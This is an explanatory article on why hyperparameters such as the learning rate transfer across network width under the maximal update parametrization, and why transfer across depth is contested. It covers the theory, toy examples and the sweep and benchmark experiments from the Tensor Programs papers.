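# Why hyperparameters transfer across the width of neural networks, and why depth is harder

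## Width, depth and what it means to transfer a hyperparameter

Hyperparameter transfer means finding good training settings on a small neural network and reusing them on a much larger one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights gradually until the function's outputs fit a body of data. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training starts. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is probably the most important hyperparameter, and most research on transfer concerns it.

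A network can be made larger by increasing its width or its depth. Researchers know how to rescale the settings with width so that the best learning rate for a narrow network is also the best, or nearly the best, for a wide one, but they disagree about how to do this for depth.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly those scores match the text that actually followed, and training aims to lower it.

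An embedding layer first turns each token into a vector, a list of n numbers, and n is the width of the network. The vector then passes through a long series of residual blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

new h = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector entering the block and F is the function the block computes. Attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions in the text, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. An output layer converts the final vector into scores. The depth L is the number of blocks or, in many papers, the number of attention-and-MLP pairs. This factor of two doesn't affect rules for how settings should change as L grows.

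The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which made hyperparameter transfer a practical method, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. Meta's LLaMA models have 80 layers at 70 billion parameters and 126 at 405 billion (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, *Don't be lazy*, 2025). A standard transformer layer of width n has an attention block with four n × n weight matrices and an MLP block with two n × 4n matrices. That is 12n² weights per layer, or 12n²L for L layers, so doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. For the GPT-3 version, the formula gives about 6.4 billion weights, close to the nominal 6.7 billion.

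Width and depth also change the computation differently. Each coordinate of a block's output comes from weighted sums over the coordinates of a vector, so a wider network has longer sums. A deeper network has more sequential steps, each of which works on the output of earlier steps. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, point out that the vector grows from block to block, so its final size depends on L. The natural remedy is a residual multiplier, a factor L^-α that shrinks F(h) before the block adds it. Much of the argument about depth concerns the right value of α.

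### The settings

Before training, software fills each weight matrix with random numbers, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of that distribution is the initialisation scale. When n independent random terms are added into one coordinate, their total is typically about √n in size, so with a fixed initialisation scale, a wider network would start out with larger numbers flowing through it. *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization* (2024), from the AI chip maker Cerebras, explains the standard fix, which is to give the weights a variance proportional to 1/n. Common software does this by default and uses one learning rate for every layer. These rules are called the standard parametrization, or SP.

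The optimiser is the procedure that updates the weights using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient g from a small random batch of data and subtracts η·g from the weights, where η is the learning rate. A weight with a gradient ten times larger moves ten times as far.

Adam, the usual choice for language models along with its variant AdamW, behaves differently. For every weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it subtracts

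η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (A correction for the first few steps makes no difference here.) Multiply every gradient by 100, and both m and √v grow a hundredfold, so the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, gives η as an approximate ceiling on how far any weight can move in one step. Theorists often simplify further and treat Adam as if it kept only the sign of each gradient. This has a direct consequence for scaling. If an engineer shrinks the output of a block by some factor, the gradients inside that block shrink too, so SGD takes smaller steps there and Adam does not. Scaling rules for the two optimisers therefore differ.

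A learning rate that is too small leaves the network undertrained when the data run out, and one that is too large makes the loss fluctuate or diverge. The final loss forms a valley when plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fits a parabola to that valley and takes the parabola's lowest point as the best learning rate.

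### Why nobody tunes the largest models directly

Every point on the valley is a complete training run. Zhou and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven initialisation scales on their small model, and testing every combination of those two settings would take 49 runs. Real searches cover more settings. The search for the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* tried about 200 random combinations, according to Cerebras, on a model with about 40 million parameters. The same search on the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have meant training it about 200 times, and the main phase of a large run now often lasts weeks or months.

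According to Cerebras, developers have mostly reused the settings of earlier models of about the same size. Cerebras also plots the learning rates of well-known models trained under SP against their width. The rates follow a rough trend, found through years of expensive trial and error, but the largest models deviate from it. Cerebras suggests that the developers of those models could not afford to tune them properly, which is plausible, but the plot alone cannot establish it.

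The alternative is to tune a small proxy model and use the resulting hyperparameters to train the large target model. In the GPT-3 case, the proxy had the same depth as the target but a width of only 256, and 168 times fewer parameters.

### Parametrization and transfer, defined

*Tensor Programs V* uses "parametrization" to mean a rule for how hyperparameters change with the size of the network. The rule need not fix their values at any particular size. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, writes such a rule as a list of exponents. In a network of width n, each layer's initial weights have a variance of n raised to some fixed power, and the optimiser uses the learning rate η·n^-c. The parametrization specifies the exponents but leaves the constant η to be tuned.

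Suppose that a learning rate of 0.001 works best at width 256. At width 4,096, the rule gives 0.001 if c = 0 and 0.0000625, one sixteenth as much, if c = 1. Both values of c give 0.001 at width 256, so experiments at that width alone can't distinguish them.

Let ηₙ be the value of the constant that gives the lowest loss at width n. Hayou says that the learning rate transfers if ηₙ converges to a fixed number η∞, greater than zero, as n grows. (The convergence is in probability because the best value depends on the random initial weights.) If η∞ could be zero, a best value that shrank towards zero would count as transferring, even though a learning rate of zero trains nothing. For transfer to be useful in practice, ηₙ must also be close to its limit at widths people can train, say a thousand. The definition for depth is the same, with L in place of n.

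The small and large networks reach their lowest loss at the same hyperparameters, but that loss can differ between them, and it should. *Tensor Programs V* observes that if a proxy were so large that it already computed nearly the same function as the target, there would be no reason to train the target. Transfer is useful at sizes where the best hyperparameters have stopped changing but the loss still falls as the network grows. Experiments show that such sizes exist, but the paper leaves the reason as a theoretical puzzle.

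In a steep valley, a small shift of the minimum makes the transferred value perform much worse, whereas on a nearly flat floor even a large shift makes little difference, so it is hard to tell a good scaling rule from a mediocre one by experiment. *Tensor Programs V* also excludes from its claim hyperparameters that mainly guard against overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as on the model.

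### A toy problem

The same paper explains why a scaling rule can hold an optimum still with a problem that contains no network at all. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, let f be some fixed function, and choose c to minimise

Fₙ(c) = E f(c(x₁ + … + xₙ))

where E denotes the average over all draws of the x's. The x's play the part of the random initial weights, c is the hyperparameter, f is the loss after training, and n is the width.

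By the central limit theorem, the sum divided by √n approaches a standard normal variable z as n grows. The undivided sum keeps spreading out, so the best c has to shrink as n rises. If we write c = a/√n, the quantity to minimise approaches E f(a·z), which does not depend on n. If that limit has one clear minimum, the best a for every large n lies near it, so the best values of a for different large n are close to one another.

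As an example of how fast this happens, let each x be a coin flip worth +1 or −1, and let f(s) = (s² − 1)², which penalises any s other than 1 or −1. Multiplying out gives Fₙ(c) = (3n² − 2n)c⁴ − 2nc² + 1, which is smallest at c = 1/√(3n − 2).

| n | best c | best a = c√n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| 16 | 0.147 | 0.590 |
| 256 | 0.0361 | 0.578 |
| 4,096 | 0.00902 | 0.577 |

Tuning c at n = 16 and copying it to n = 4,096 gives a loss of more than 23,000, where the best possible is 0.667. Copying a instead of c, with the problem unchanged, gives a loss within a thousandth of the best.

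Shrinking c too fast also fails. With c = a/n, the input to f goes to zero for any fixed a, so the limit exists but is flat, and the best a grows like 0.577·√n. A stable limit is therefore not enough, because the hyperparameter must also still matter in the limit. The same problem can occur in networks. Under SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, a very wide network has a well-defined limit, but its internal representations hardly change during training, and *Tensor Programs V* finds no transfer there. When the limit is stable and the hyperparameter still matters in it, the reasoning carries over to networks directly. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, describe finite networks as approximations to an infinite one, so two networks that are close to the same limit over the whole range of settings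 under consideration should have similar best settings.

Extending the toy problem shows why the scaling rules have to cover every hyperparameter at once. Suppose two hyperparameters, c₁ and c₂, multiply the sum, giving (c₁ + c₂)(x₁ + … + xₙ), and that c₁ is correctly rescaled as a₁/√n but c₂ stays at 0.1. In the coin-flip case, the best a₁ is then 0.19 at n = 16 and −5.8 at n = 4,096, because c₁ has to cancel the growing error from c₂. So if the best learning rate drifts with width in a real experiment, the rule for the learning rate may be wrong, or it may be right and some other setting, perhaps one as obscure as Adam's ε, may have the wrong scaling.

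The toy model has a single sum of independent terms. Training breaks that independence because weights become correlated with the vectors they multiply. A sum of correlated terms grows in proportion to n rather than √n, so different layers need scaling by different powers of n. The maximal update parametrization (µP) is the set of powers that keeps each layer's learned change the same size at every width.

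By 2022, *Tensor Programs V* had shown, in theory and in experiments up to the GPT-3 model, that the best settings transfer across width under µP. In 2023 Yang and colleagues found a rule for depth that works when each residual block contains a single weight matrix, but argued that no such rule could work robustly for transformers, whose blocks contain more. Since 2025 others have contested this. Dey and colleagues report transfer when each block's output is divided by the depth L, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues report it for division by √L as well. In 2026 Shigida, Hanin and Gromov concluded in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* that transfer when dividing by L^α, for any α other than 1, "is not a settled issue". The question is whether some rule makes the best settings for a shallow transformer the best for a deep one too, and if so, which rule.

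## How the maximal update parametrization holds the best learning rate fixed as width grows

The standard parametrization (SP) scales the initial weights to suit an untrained network, in which sums of n terms grow like √n. Training creates correlated sums that grow like n, and the maximal update parametrization (µP) accounts for these as well by adjusting the initial weights and learning rate of each layer.

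### One training step in a two-layer network

The smallest example in *Tensor Programs V* has one input number x, n hidden coordinates and one output number:

f(x) = VᵀUx = (V₁U₁ + … + VₙUₙ)·x

U and V are lists of n weights. U turns the input x into a hidden vector Ux, like an embedding layer, and V turns Ux into the output. Under SP, the entries of U start with variance 1 and the entries of V with variance 1/n. Each product VᵢUᵢ is then about 1/√n in size with a random sign, and the sum of all n products is of order 1, meaning its size does not depend on n.

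Now take one step of SGD. The gradient of the output with respect to V is Ux, and with respect to U it is Vx, so the step replaces V by V + θU and U by U + θV. Here θ is the learning rate η times a number that depends on x and on how far the output is from its target. The new output is

(VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)·x

VᵀV and UᵀU are each a sum of n squares. The squares average 1/n in VᵀV and 1 in UᵀU, so VᵀV is about 1 and UᵀU is about n. The output therefore changes by about θn.

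Suppose x = 1, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and VᵀU is 0 at the start. Then θ = η, and the output after one step is about η(n + 1). The best learning rate for this step brings the output to 1, so η = 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00024 at width 4,096. Using the rate for width 256 at width 4,096 would give an output of about 16.

µP gives V a smaller initial variance, 1/n² instead of 1/n, and uses a learning rate of η/n for V and ηn for U. The same step now gives

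(VᵀU + θUᵀU/n + θnVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)·x

Both middle terms are now close to θ at any width, and VᵀU is only about 1/√n. In the numerical example, the output after the step is 2η, so the best learning rate is 0.5 at every width, apart from random fluctuations that shrink as n grows.

### Why lowering the learning rate is not enough

Under SP, a learning rate proportional to 1/n stops the output from blowing up in the example, but it also makes the updates to U very small. The step changes U by θV, where θ is about 1/n and the entries of V are about 1/√n, so each entry of U moves by about n^(-3/2). At width 4,096 that is roughly four millionths, against an initial size of 1. The output layer does all the fitting, and the hidden vector stays where the random initial weights put it. Under µP, U moves by θnV, which is a sizeable fraction of U.

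Transformers trained with Adam have the same difficulty. Adam moves every weight by about η per step. A coordinate of a word embedding is a single weight, so it moves by about η however wide the network is, while a coordinate of a hidden layer's output combines the changes of n weights. *Tensor Programs V* measured these effects over the first four Adam steps. In SP, the changes in the output scores and attention scores grew with width, but the changes in the word embeddings did not. Under µP, none of the three depended on width. A single learning rate low enough to control the scores of a very wide SP transformer therefore leaves its embeddings almost untrained, however carefully that rate is tuned. This suggests that µP should give a better wide model as well as a more predictable one.

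### The rules for each type of layer

The general derivation in *Tensor Programs V* starts from three requirements. Throughout training, the coordinates of every internal vector should be of order 1, the network's output should not grow with the width n, and every layer should change as much as it can without violating the first two requirements.

Suppose a hidden n × n weight matrix W receives a vector h with coordinates of order 1. At initialisation, the random terms in each output sum largely cancel, so entries of size 1/√n produce an output of order 1. An SGD update for one example has the form −η·g·hᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. When the updated matrix multiplies h again, the update contributes −η·g·(hᵀh), and hᵀh is of order n. For this contribution to be of order 1, the update's entries must be of size 1/n, a factor of √n smaller than the initial weights.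 Later inputs differ from h but correlate with it, so their inner products with h are also of order n.

The same argument works for Adam, with the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient. If the coordinates of the layer's input h are roughly standard normal, one sign-only step of size η changes each output coordinate by about 0.8·η·n, where n is the width. With η = 0.001, the change is 0.2 at width 256 and 3.3 at width 4,096, while the coordinates are of size 1. Scaling the hidden learning rate as 1/n from its value at width 256 keeps the change at 0.2.

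An output weight vector also sums over n coordinates that come to agree in sign, so its initial entries and its updates should both have size 1/n. Input weights sum over a number of inputs that doesn't grow with the network, so their entries and updates should both be of order 1. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, behave like input weights whose input is always 1.

For SGD, the learning rates also depend on the size of the gradients. When the output weights have size 1/n, the gradients reaching the hidden layers also have size 1/n. Hidden matrices need updates of that size, so their learning rate can stay constant as n grows. Input weights need updates n times larger than their gradients, so their learning rate grows in proportion to n. Output weights have gradients of order 1 but need updates of size 1/n, so their learning rate shrinks as 1/n. The table gives these rules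 as multiples of a tuned constant. SP uses the same learning rate in every row.

| Layer | Initial variance, SP | Initial variance, µP | SGD learning rate, µP | Adam learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | constant | constant | n | 1 |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

One line in the appendix of *Tensor Programs V* gives n as the Adam learning rate for input weights. This conflicts with the paper's table, and Adam needs no such factor because its step doesn't depend on the gradient's size. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) condenses the Adam column into one formula, in which the learning rate of any weight matrix is proportional to 1/fan-in. The fan-in is the number of inputs that each of the matrix's outputs sums over.

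Tables in other papers can look different and still describe the same networks. Multiplying a layer's output by a factor s and dividing its initial weights by s does not change the function the network computes. Also dividing the layer's learning rate by s for Adam, or by s² for SGD, keeps training the same. With s = 1/n, the µP output layer has initial weights of size 1 and an unscaled Adam learning rate, and the network divides its final scores by n. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) describes µP in this form. It is convenient for the many language models that use one matrix as both embedding and output layer, because both uses then need the same initial size and learning rate. Implementations usually replace n with n/n₀, where n₀ is a chosen base width, so that µP and SP match at n₀ and diverge as the width moves away from it.

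### Attention

Transformers need one further change, to the scaling of attention scores. Each attention head gives every position in the text a query vector q and a key vector k, both of dimension d, and scores pairs of positions by the dot product q·k. If the number of heads stays fixed, d grows with the width of the network. The usual formula divides the score by √d, which is right for an untrained network, where q and k are unrelated and the terms of their dot product largely cancel. Training makes q and k correlated, because attention works by giving matching queries and keys a high score. The dot product then grows like d, so the score should be divided by d instead.

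Suppose the coordinates have size 1 and a correlation of 0.1. The score divided by √d is then 0.8 at d = 64 and 3.2 at d = 1,024. The block exponentiates these scores to set each position's weight, so scores that grow with width would push nearly all the weight onto a few positions. µP instead divides by d, which gives 0.1 in both cases. If a designer widens the network by adding heads and keeps d fixed, the choice of divisor doesn't affect the scaling.

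### The infinite-width limit

These rules keep each layer's change at a fixed size, but the best settings stop moving only if the whole training run approaches a fixed limit as n grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that it does for multilayer perceptrons trained with SGD, provided the number of steps does not grow with the width. Their central observation is that, at any time during training, the coordinates of any vector inside a wide network behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. An average over many independent draws lies close to its expected value, so quantities such as UᵀU/n, which vary between random initialisations in a narrow network, are nearly constant in a wide one. The output depends on the weights through such averages, so it becomes predictable too.

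The main difficulty in the proof is that trained weights are not independent of the vectors they multiply. Take a random n × n matrix A whose entries have variance 1/n, and let x be Aᵀ times a vector of ones. Each coordinate of x is roughly standard normal. If x were independent of A, the coordinates of Ax would have mean 0 and variance 1. Because x is computed from A, their mean is 1 instead, while their variance is still 1. The Tensor Programs technique accounts for such correlations by representing a computation as a series of matrix multiplications and coordinate-by-coordinate functions. A result that Yang and Hu call the Master Theorem then gives the distribution of the coordinates at every stage. Yang and Hu treated an entire SGD training run as one such computation.

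Yang and Hu also classified the alternatives. Their family of parametrizations, which includes SP and µP, allows any power of the width n in each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial scale and the learning rate. Some members blow up as n grows, and in others training leaves the network's function unchanged. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining member has either a feature learning limit or a kernel limit at infinite width, but never both. In a feature learning limit, training changes the final hidden vector by an amount that does not vanish. In a kernel limit, the network follows kernel gradient descent.

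The kernel here is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x also changes the output at x′. In a kernel limit, the NTK keeps its initial value throughout training, so the network trains like a linear model on fixed random features. The neural tangent parametrization (NTP) has such a limit. It initializes all weights with variance 1, multiplies each hidden and output matrix by 1/√n, where n is the width, and uses a learning rate that does not depend on n.

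In the two-layer example, the network under NTP is f(x) = VᵀUx/√n. One step moves the output by an amount of order 1, as under µP, but each entry of U moves by only about 1/√n, so the hidden vector barely changes in a wide network. The best learning rate for the first step is again 0.5 at every width. A stable best learning rate after one step therefore doesn't distinguish µP from NTP, and the argument for µP has to be based on how the features change over a longer run.

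Yang and Hu compared the µP and NTK limits on two tasks where features matter: Word2Vec, which learns similar vectors for words with similar meanings, and few-shot image classification on the Omniglot dataset. They computed the infinite-width limits exactly. On both tasks, the µP limit did better than the NTK limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. The word vectors learned in the µP limit separated American cities from states, while those learned in the NTK limit were essentially random. Yang and Hu also trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found that the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under SP and stayed constant under µP.

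### Why µP is the only candidate for width

*Tensor Programs V* uses this classification to argue that no other parametrization in the family can transfer hyperparameters across width in general. A parametrization that blows up has no limit for the best settings to approach. A parametrization in the kernel regime has a limit, but that limit is a poor model of the finite networks people train, because those networks learn features and the limit does not. On Word2Vec, the NTK limit performs so badly that changing its hyperparameters has no effect, although they matter a great deal in finite networks on the same task. SP trained by SGD with a learning rate proportional to 1/n has the same problem, because its limit is also a kernel limit.

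The remaining alternatives to µP do learn features, but each updates at least one layer by less than the maximum. As n grows, the effect of that layer's updates shrinks to zero, and so does the effect of its learning rate. That learning rate still matters in a finite network, so its best value can't be inferred from the limit. For example, when SP is trained by Adam with a rate proportional to 1/n, the embeddings freeze in the limit. Under µP, every layer's learning rate continues to matter in the limit.

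The argument persuasively settles which powers of n are possible candidates, but it is weaker on what happens at practical widths. A parametrization that must eventually fail could still transfer well between widths of 512 and 4,096 if the layer whose contribution fades matters little for the task, and µP could converge too slowly to be useful. *Tensor Programs V* also relies on a limit that describes networks much wider than the number of training steps, a condition real training runs do not meet.

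### The Tensor Programs papers in order

µP came out of a series of papers by Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, and collaborators. The first three, by Yang alone, concerned networks at or near initialisation. They proved, for practically any architecture, that the outputs of a wide untrained network follow a joint normal distribution and that its NTK settles to a fixed limit. The fourth paper, by Yang and Hu, extended the method from the first pass through the network to the whole of SGD training, classified the possible limits and introduced µP. *Tensor Programs V* followed in 2022 with rules for Adam, which it derived by informal reasoning, and with the tuning experiments. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) gave the formal treatment of Adam and other adaptive optimisers, for general architectures. *Tensor Programs VI*, also from 2023, turned to depth.

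### The same rules from the spectral norm

The proofs in the series are long, and Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) noted in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that few practitioners understood the principles behind µP. They gave a much shorter derivation based on the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Their condition is that the spectral norm of every weight matrix, and of every update to it, should scale like √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. The norm should therefore be of order 1 for a square hidden matrix and of order 1/√n for an output vector of n weights.

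If a weight matrix and its update both have the right norm, neither the layer's output nor the change in that output can be too large. They could still be too small, since a matrix stretches most vectors by less than its norm. But a random matrix stretches a typical vector by an amount comparable to its norm, as long as the layer does not have far fewer outputs than inputs. The SGD update for a single example, −η·g·hᵀ, stretches the layer's input h by exactly the update's norm. The output and its change therefore nearly reach their upper limits. Solving for the initial scale and SGD learning rate that satisfy the norm condition gives the same powers of n as in the table above, using one formula for input, hidden and output layers.

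This version also explains how training can change a wide network's features a lot while its individual weights barely move. At width n, a random hidden matrix has entries of size 1/√n and a spectral norm of about 2, while a µP update has entries of size 1/n and a spectral norm of about 1. At width 4,096, the update's entries are therefore 64 times smaller than the initial ones. The update still changes the layer's output by about as much as the size of the initial output, because it is concentrated in one direction, while the initial matrix spreads its effect over thousands.

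With more than one training example per step, the update points in several directions at once, and the argument relies on the assumptions that the batch size does not grow with width and that the examples' updates do not cancel each other. Yang, Simon and Bernstein measured the stable rank, which is the effective number of directions in a matrix, of real updates in networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10. It stayed below 10 out of a possible 300 even for large batches. They also proved that exceeding the condition's scaling in any layer makes training blow up as width grows.

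### From equal updates to equal learning rates

If a network's training approaches a limit as width grows, its best learning rate should too, but nobody had proved this, even for simple networks, until 2025. Hayou then proved it for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. The proof assumes squared error and gradient descent on the full dataset. For simplicity, it freezes the input and output weights and trains only the L hidden matrices.

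After one step, the output is a polynomial in η, because every updated matrix contributes a factor that is linear in η. Under µP, the coefficient of η^j shrinks like n^(-(j-1)/2) or faster. In a wide network only the linear term survives, and the loss as a function of η becomes a parabola with its minimum at

η∞ = (m/L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²

where m is the number of training examples, y lists their targets, and K contains the dot products between pairs of inputs, divided by the input dimension. The best rate at width n differs from η∞ by an amount of order 1/√n. Under SP the best rate goes to zero. At later steps the higher powers of η no longer vanish, but Hayou proved that the best rate still converges to a positive number, on the assumption that the limiting loss has a single lowest point. The proof gives no speed of convergence for these steps.

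In Hayou's simulations with widths from 128 to 8,192, the gap shrank at the predicted speed up to width 1,024 and faster than predicted beyond that, which remains unexplained. For networks with a nonlinear function, or trained with Adam, the evidence is limited to small experiments on synthetic data, in which the best rate was also stable. The formula for η∞ contains a factor of 1/L, so in these networks, which have no residual connections, doubling the depth halves the best first-step learning rate, and µP's width rules don't correct for this.

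Hayou's theorem covers whether the best learning rate converges as width grows, but the speed of convergence matters just as much for practical tuning. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) looks for a property of training that settles at much smaller widths than the loss does. It focuses on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Sharpness limits the learning rate. On a quadratic loss with sharpness λ, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, and it converges fastest along the sharpest direction at 1/λ. If networks of different widths have the same sharpness throughout training, they should tolerate the same learning rates.

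The two-layer example shows how that can happen. Write e for UᵀU/n and v for nVᵀV, let y be the target, and keep x = 1. Under µP, one step with θ = η(y − f) changes three numbers as follows:

f → f + θ(e + v) + θ²f

e → e + 2θf + θ²v

v → v + 2θf + θ²e

The width does not appear in these updates, so two networks of different widths that start with the same f, e and v produce the same outputs at every later step. The starting values differ from 0, 1 and 1 by only about 1/√n. If the curvature calculation accounts for the two layers' different learning rates, the sharpness at the end of training is e + v. With a target of 2 and η = 0.3, three steps bring the output to 2.02 and raise e + v from 2 to 4.2, whatever the width. Under NTP, the changes in e and v are divided by n, so the sharpness of a very wide network stays at 2. Its largest stable learning rate near the end of training is therefore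 1, compared with just under a half under µP. Noci and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks with inputs of any dimension.

Their experiments show the same pattern in more realistic networks. They trained two-layer convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Under µP, the best learning rate was the same at every width, and the sharpness followed nearly the same curve, rising to a threshold near 2/η and staying there, while the training losses drifted apart. Under NTP, the sharpness fell as the networks widened, and the best rate changed with width. When they used a network of width 4,096 to approximate the infinite limit, the gap in sharpness from that network shrank during training, and the gap in loss grew. Noci and colleagues saw the same association between consistent sharpness and transfer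 in image models trained on ImageNet and in GPT-2 trained on text. The association also held when they varied depth, and networks with several layers per block had neither consistent sharpness nor transfer.

The association doesn't establish that sharpness determines the best learning rate, because in full-batch training the learning rate also partly determines the sharpness. The sharpness tends to climb until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate the experimenter chose. Two networks trained at the same rate may therefore end with the same sharpness even if a different rate would suit one of them better. Noci and colleagues accept that other factors may influence the best rate, and they didn't test larger models because curvature takes too much computation to measure. They also found that sharpness starts to fall late in training, at a time that depends on width even under µP,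 and that the best rate then shifts slightly. Zhou and colleagues cite recent work in which µP's benefit appears mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly the best learning rate must converge for transfer to save compute. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so a learning rate that is off by b raises the loss by about b². Let aₙ be the gap in best loss between width n and infinite width, and let bₙ be the gap in best learning rate. For a large compute budget, tuning a narrow proxy and training a wide target does better than directly tuning a network of intermediate width only if bₙ² shrinks faster than aₙ.

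µP does not guarantee it. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network under µP to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball. The best learning rate approached a limit, but so slowly that bₙ² shrank at about the same speed as aₙ. In another synthetic problem, the best rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. They suspect that the ball problem is hard because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of neurons to represent the answer, so that networks of practical width are still far from the limit.

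The best learning rate transferred much better in language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers similar to LLaMA with Adam, at widths up to 2,048, and found that the best learning rate at width 128 was practically the best at every width. To find out why, they split the loss reduction at each step into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix. The 60 strongest directions in each matrix accounted for most of the total reduction, and they contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The contribution from the remaining directions improved with width but depended only weakly on the learning rate near its best value. If this picture is right, the best learning rate depends mostly on a part of training that small and large networks share, and wide networks do better because of the rest. That would explain how the best settings can stop changing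 while the loss still improves, a question *Tensor Programs V* left open. The evidence so far is qualitative. When the researchers replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update over many directions, the strongest directions varied more with width and the learning rate transferred less well.

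## The experimental evidence for transfer across width

The theory behind the maximal update parametrization (µP) predicts that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as a network widens, but it gives little idea of how wide the network has to be or how much a slightly wrong rate hurts performance. Researchers test transfer in two ways. In a sweep, they train models of several widths at many learning rates and see whether the best rate changes. In a benchmark, they tune a small proxy model, train the large target once with the proxy's settings, and compare the result with an established baseline. Benchmarks can be run on much larger models, but a good result doesn't show that the transferred settings were the best ones. The early evidence, from 2022 to 2024, includes both kinds of experiment. Later work has mostly tested newer architectures and looked for cases where transfer fails.

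### The first sweeps

*Tensor Programs V* reports training networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with SGD, at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the standard parametrization (SP), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest one or made its training diverge. Under µP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

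Small transformers trained with Adam on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, behaved the same way. The researchers also varied the output multiplier, the initialisation scale and the shape of the learning rate schedule one at a time, averaging over five random seeds. The best values sometimes moved a little as the models widened, but the effect on the loss was usually very small.

### Benchmarks with a tuned proxy

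*Tensor Programs V* compared µP transfer with direct tuning on a 40-million-parameter transformer that translates German into English. The proxy had a quarter of the target's width and 4 million parameters. The same compute was enough to try 5 random combinations of settings on the target or 64 on the proxy. The researchers repeated each search 25 times and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where transfer scored 35.27 and direct tuning scored 33.62. When the researchers copied settings from an SP proxy, the target's training diverged.

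When both methods tried the same number of hyperparameter combinations, direct tuning did slightly better, so the proxy's advantage came from needing less compute per trial, which allowed many more trials. That advantage was larger on an English-to-German model with 211 million parameters. Two of three direct searches diverged and the third scored 25.69, while the median transferred search scored 26.34, close to the 26.40 of the software's default settings.

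For BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, the researchers tuned one 13-million-parameter proxy and used its settings for two targets, with 110 million and 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of six settings. Each proxy run took about 1/220 of the compute of a full run of the larger target, so the whole search used about as much compute as training that target once. Compared with well-tuned published settings, the transferred settings lowered the test loss from 1.995 to 1.970 on the smaller target and from 1.731 to 1.683 on the larger one. Copying settings under SP again led to divergence. The experiment doesn't isolate width, because the targets were also deeper than the proxy and trained for ten times as many steps.

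The GPT-3 experiment did keep depth fixed. The researchers searched over the learning rate, the initialisation scale and four multipliers on a proxy of width 256, using 7% of the compute needed to train the 6.7-billion-parameter target. The target reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. It beat the original model of the same size on most of the reported language tests, but did worse on one, the few-shot version of LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. Overall, it was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

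The researchers disclosed two problems with the comparison. They had meant the new baseline to encode positions in the text with relative attention, as the target did, but found after the experiments that it used the older absolute attention. The transferred model also diverged often in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained it in 32-bit, while the baseline used 16-bit. They lacked the compute to rerun the baseline. The gap of 0.05 in loss therefore combines the effects of better settings, a different attention type and higher precision. The result is good evidence that tuning a small proxy can find settings that work well in a model 168 times its size, but weak evidence of how much the settings alone contributed to the gap.

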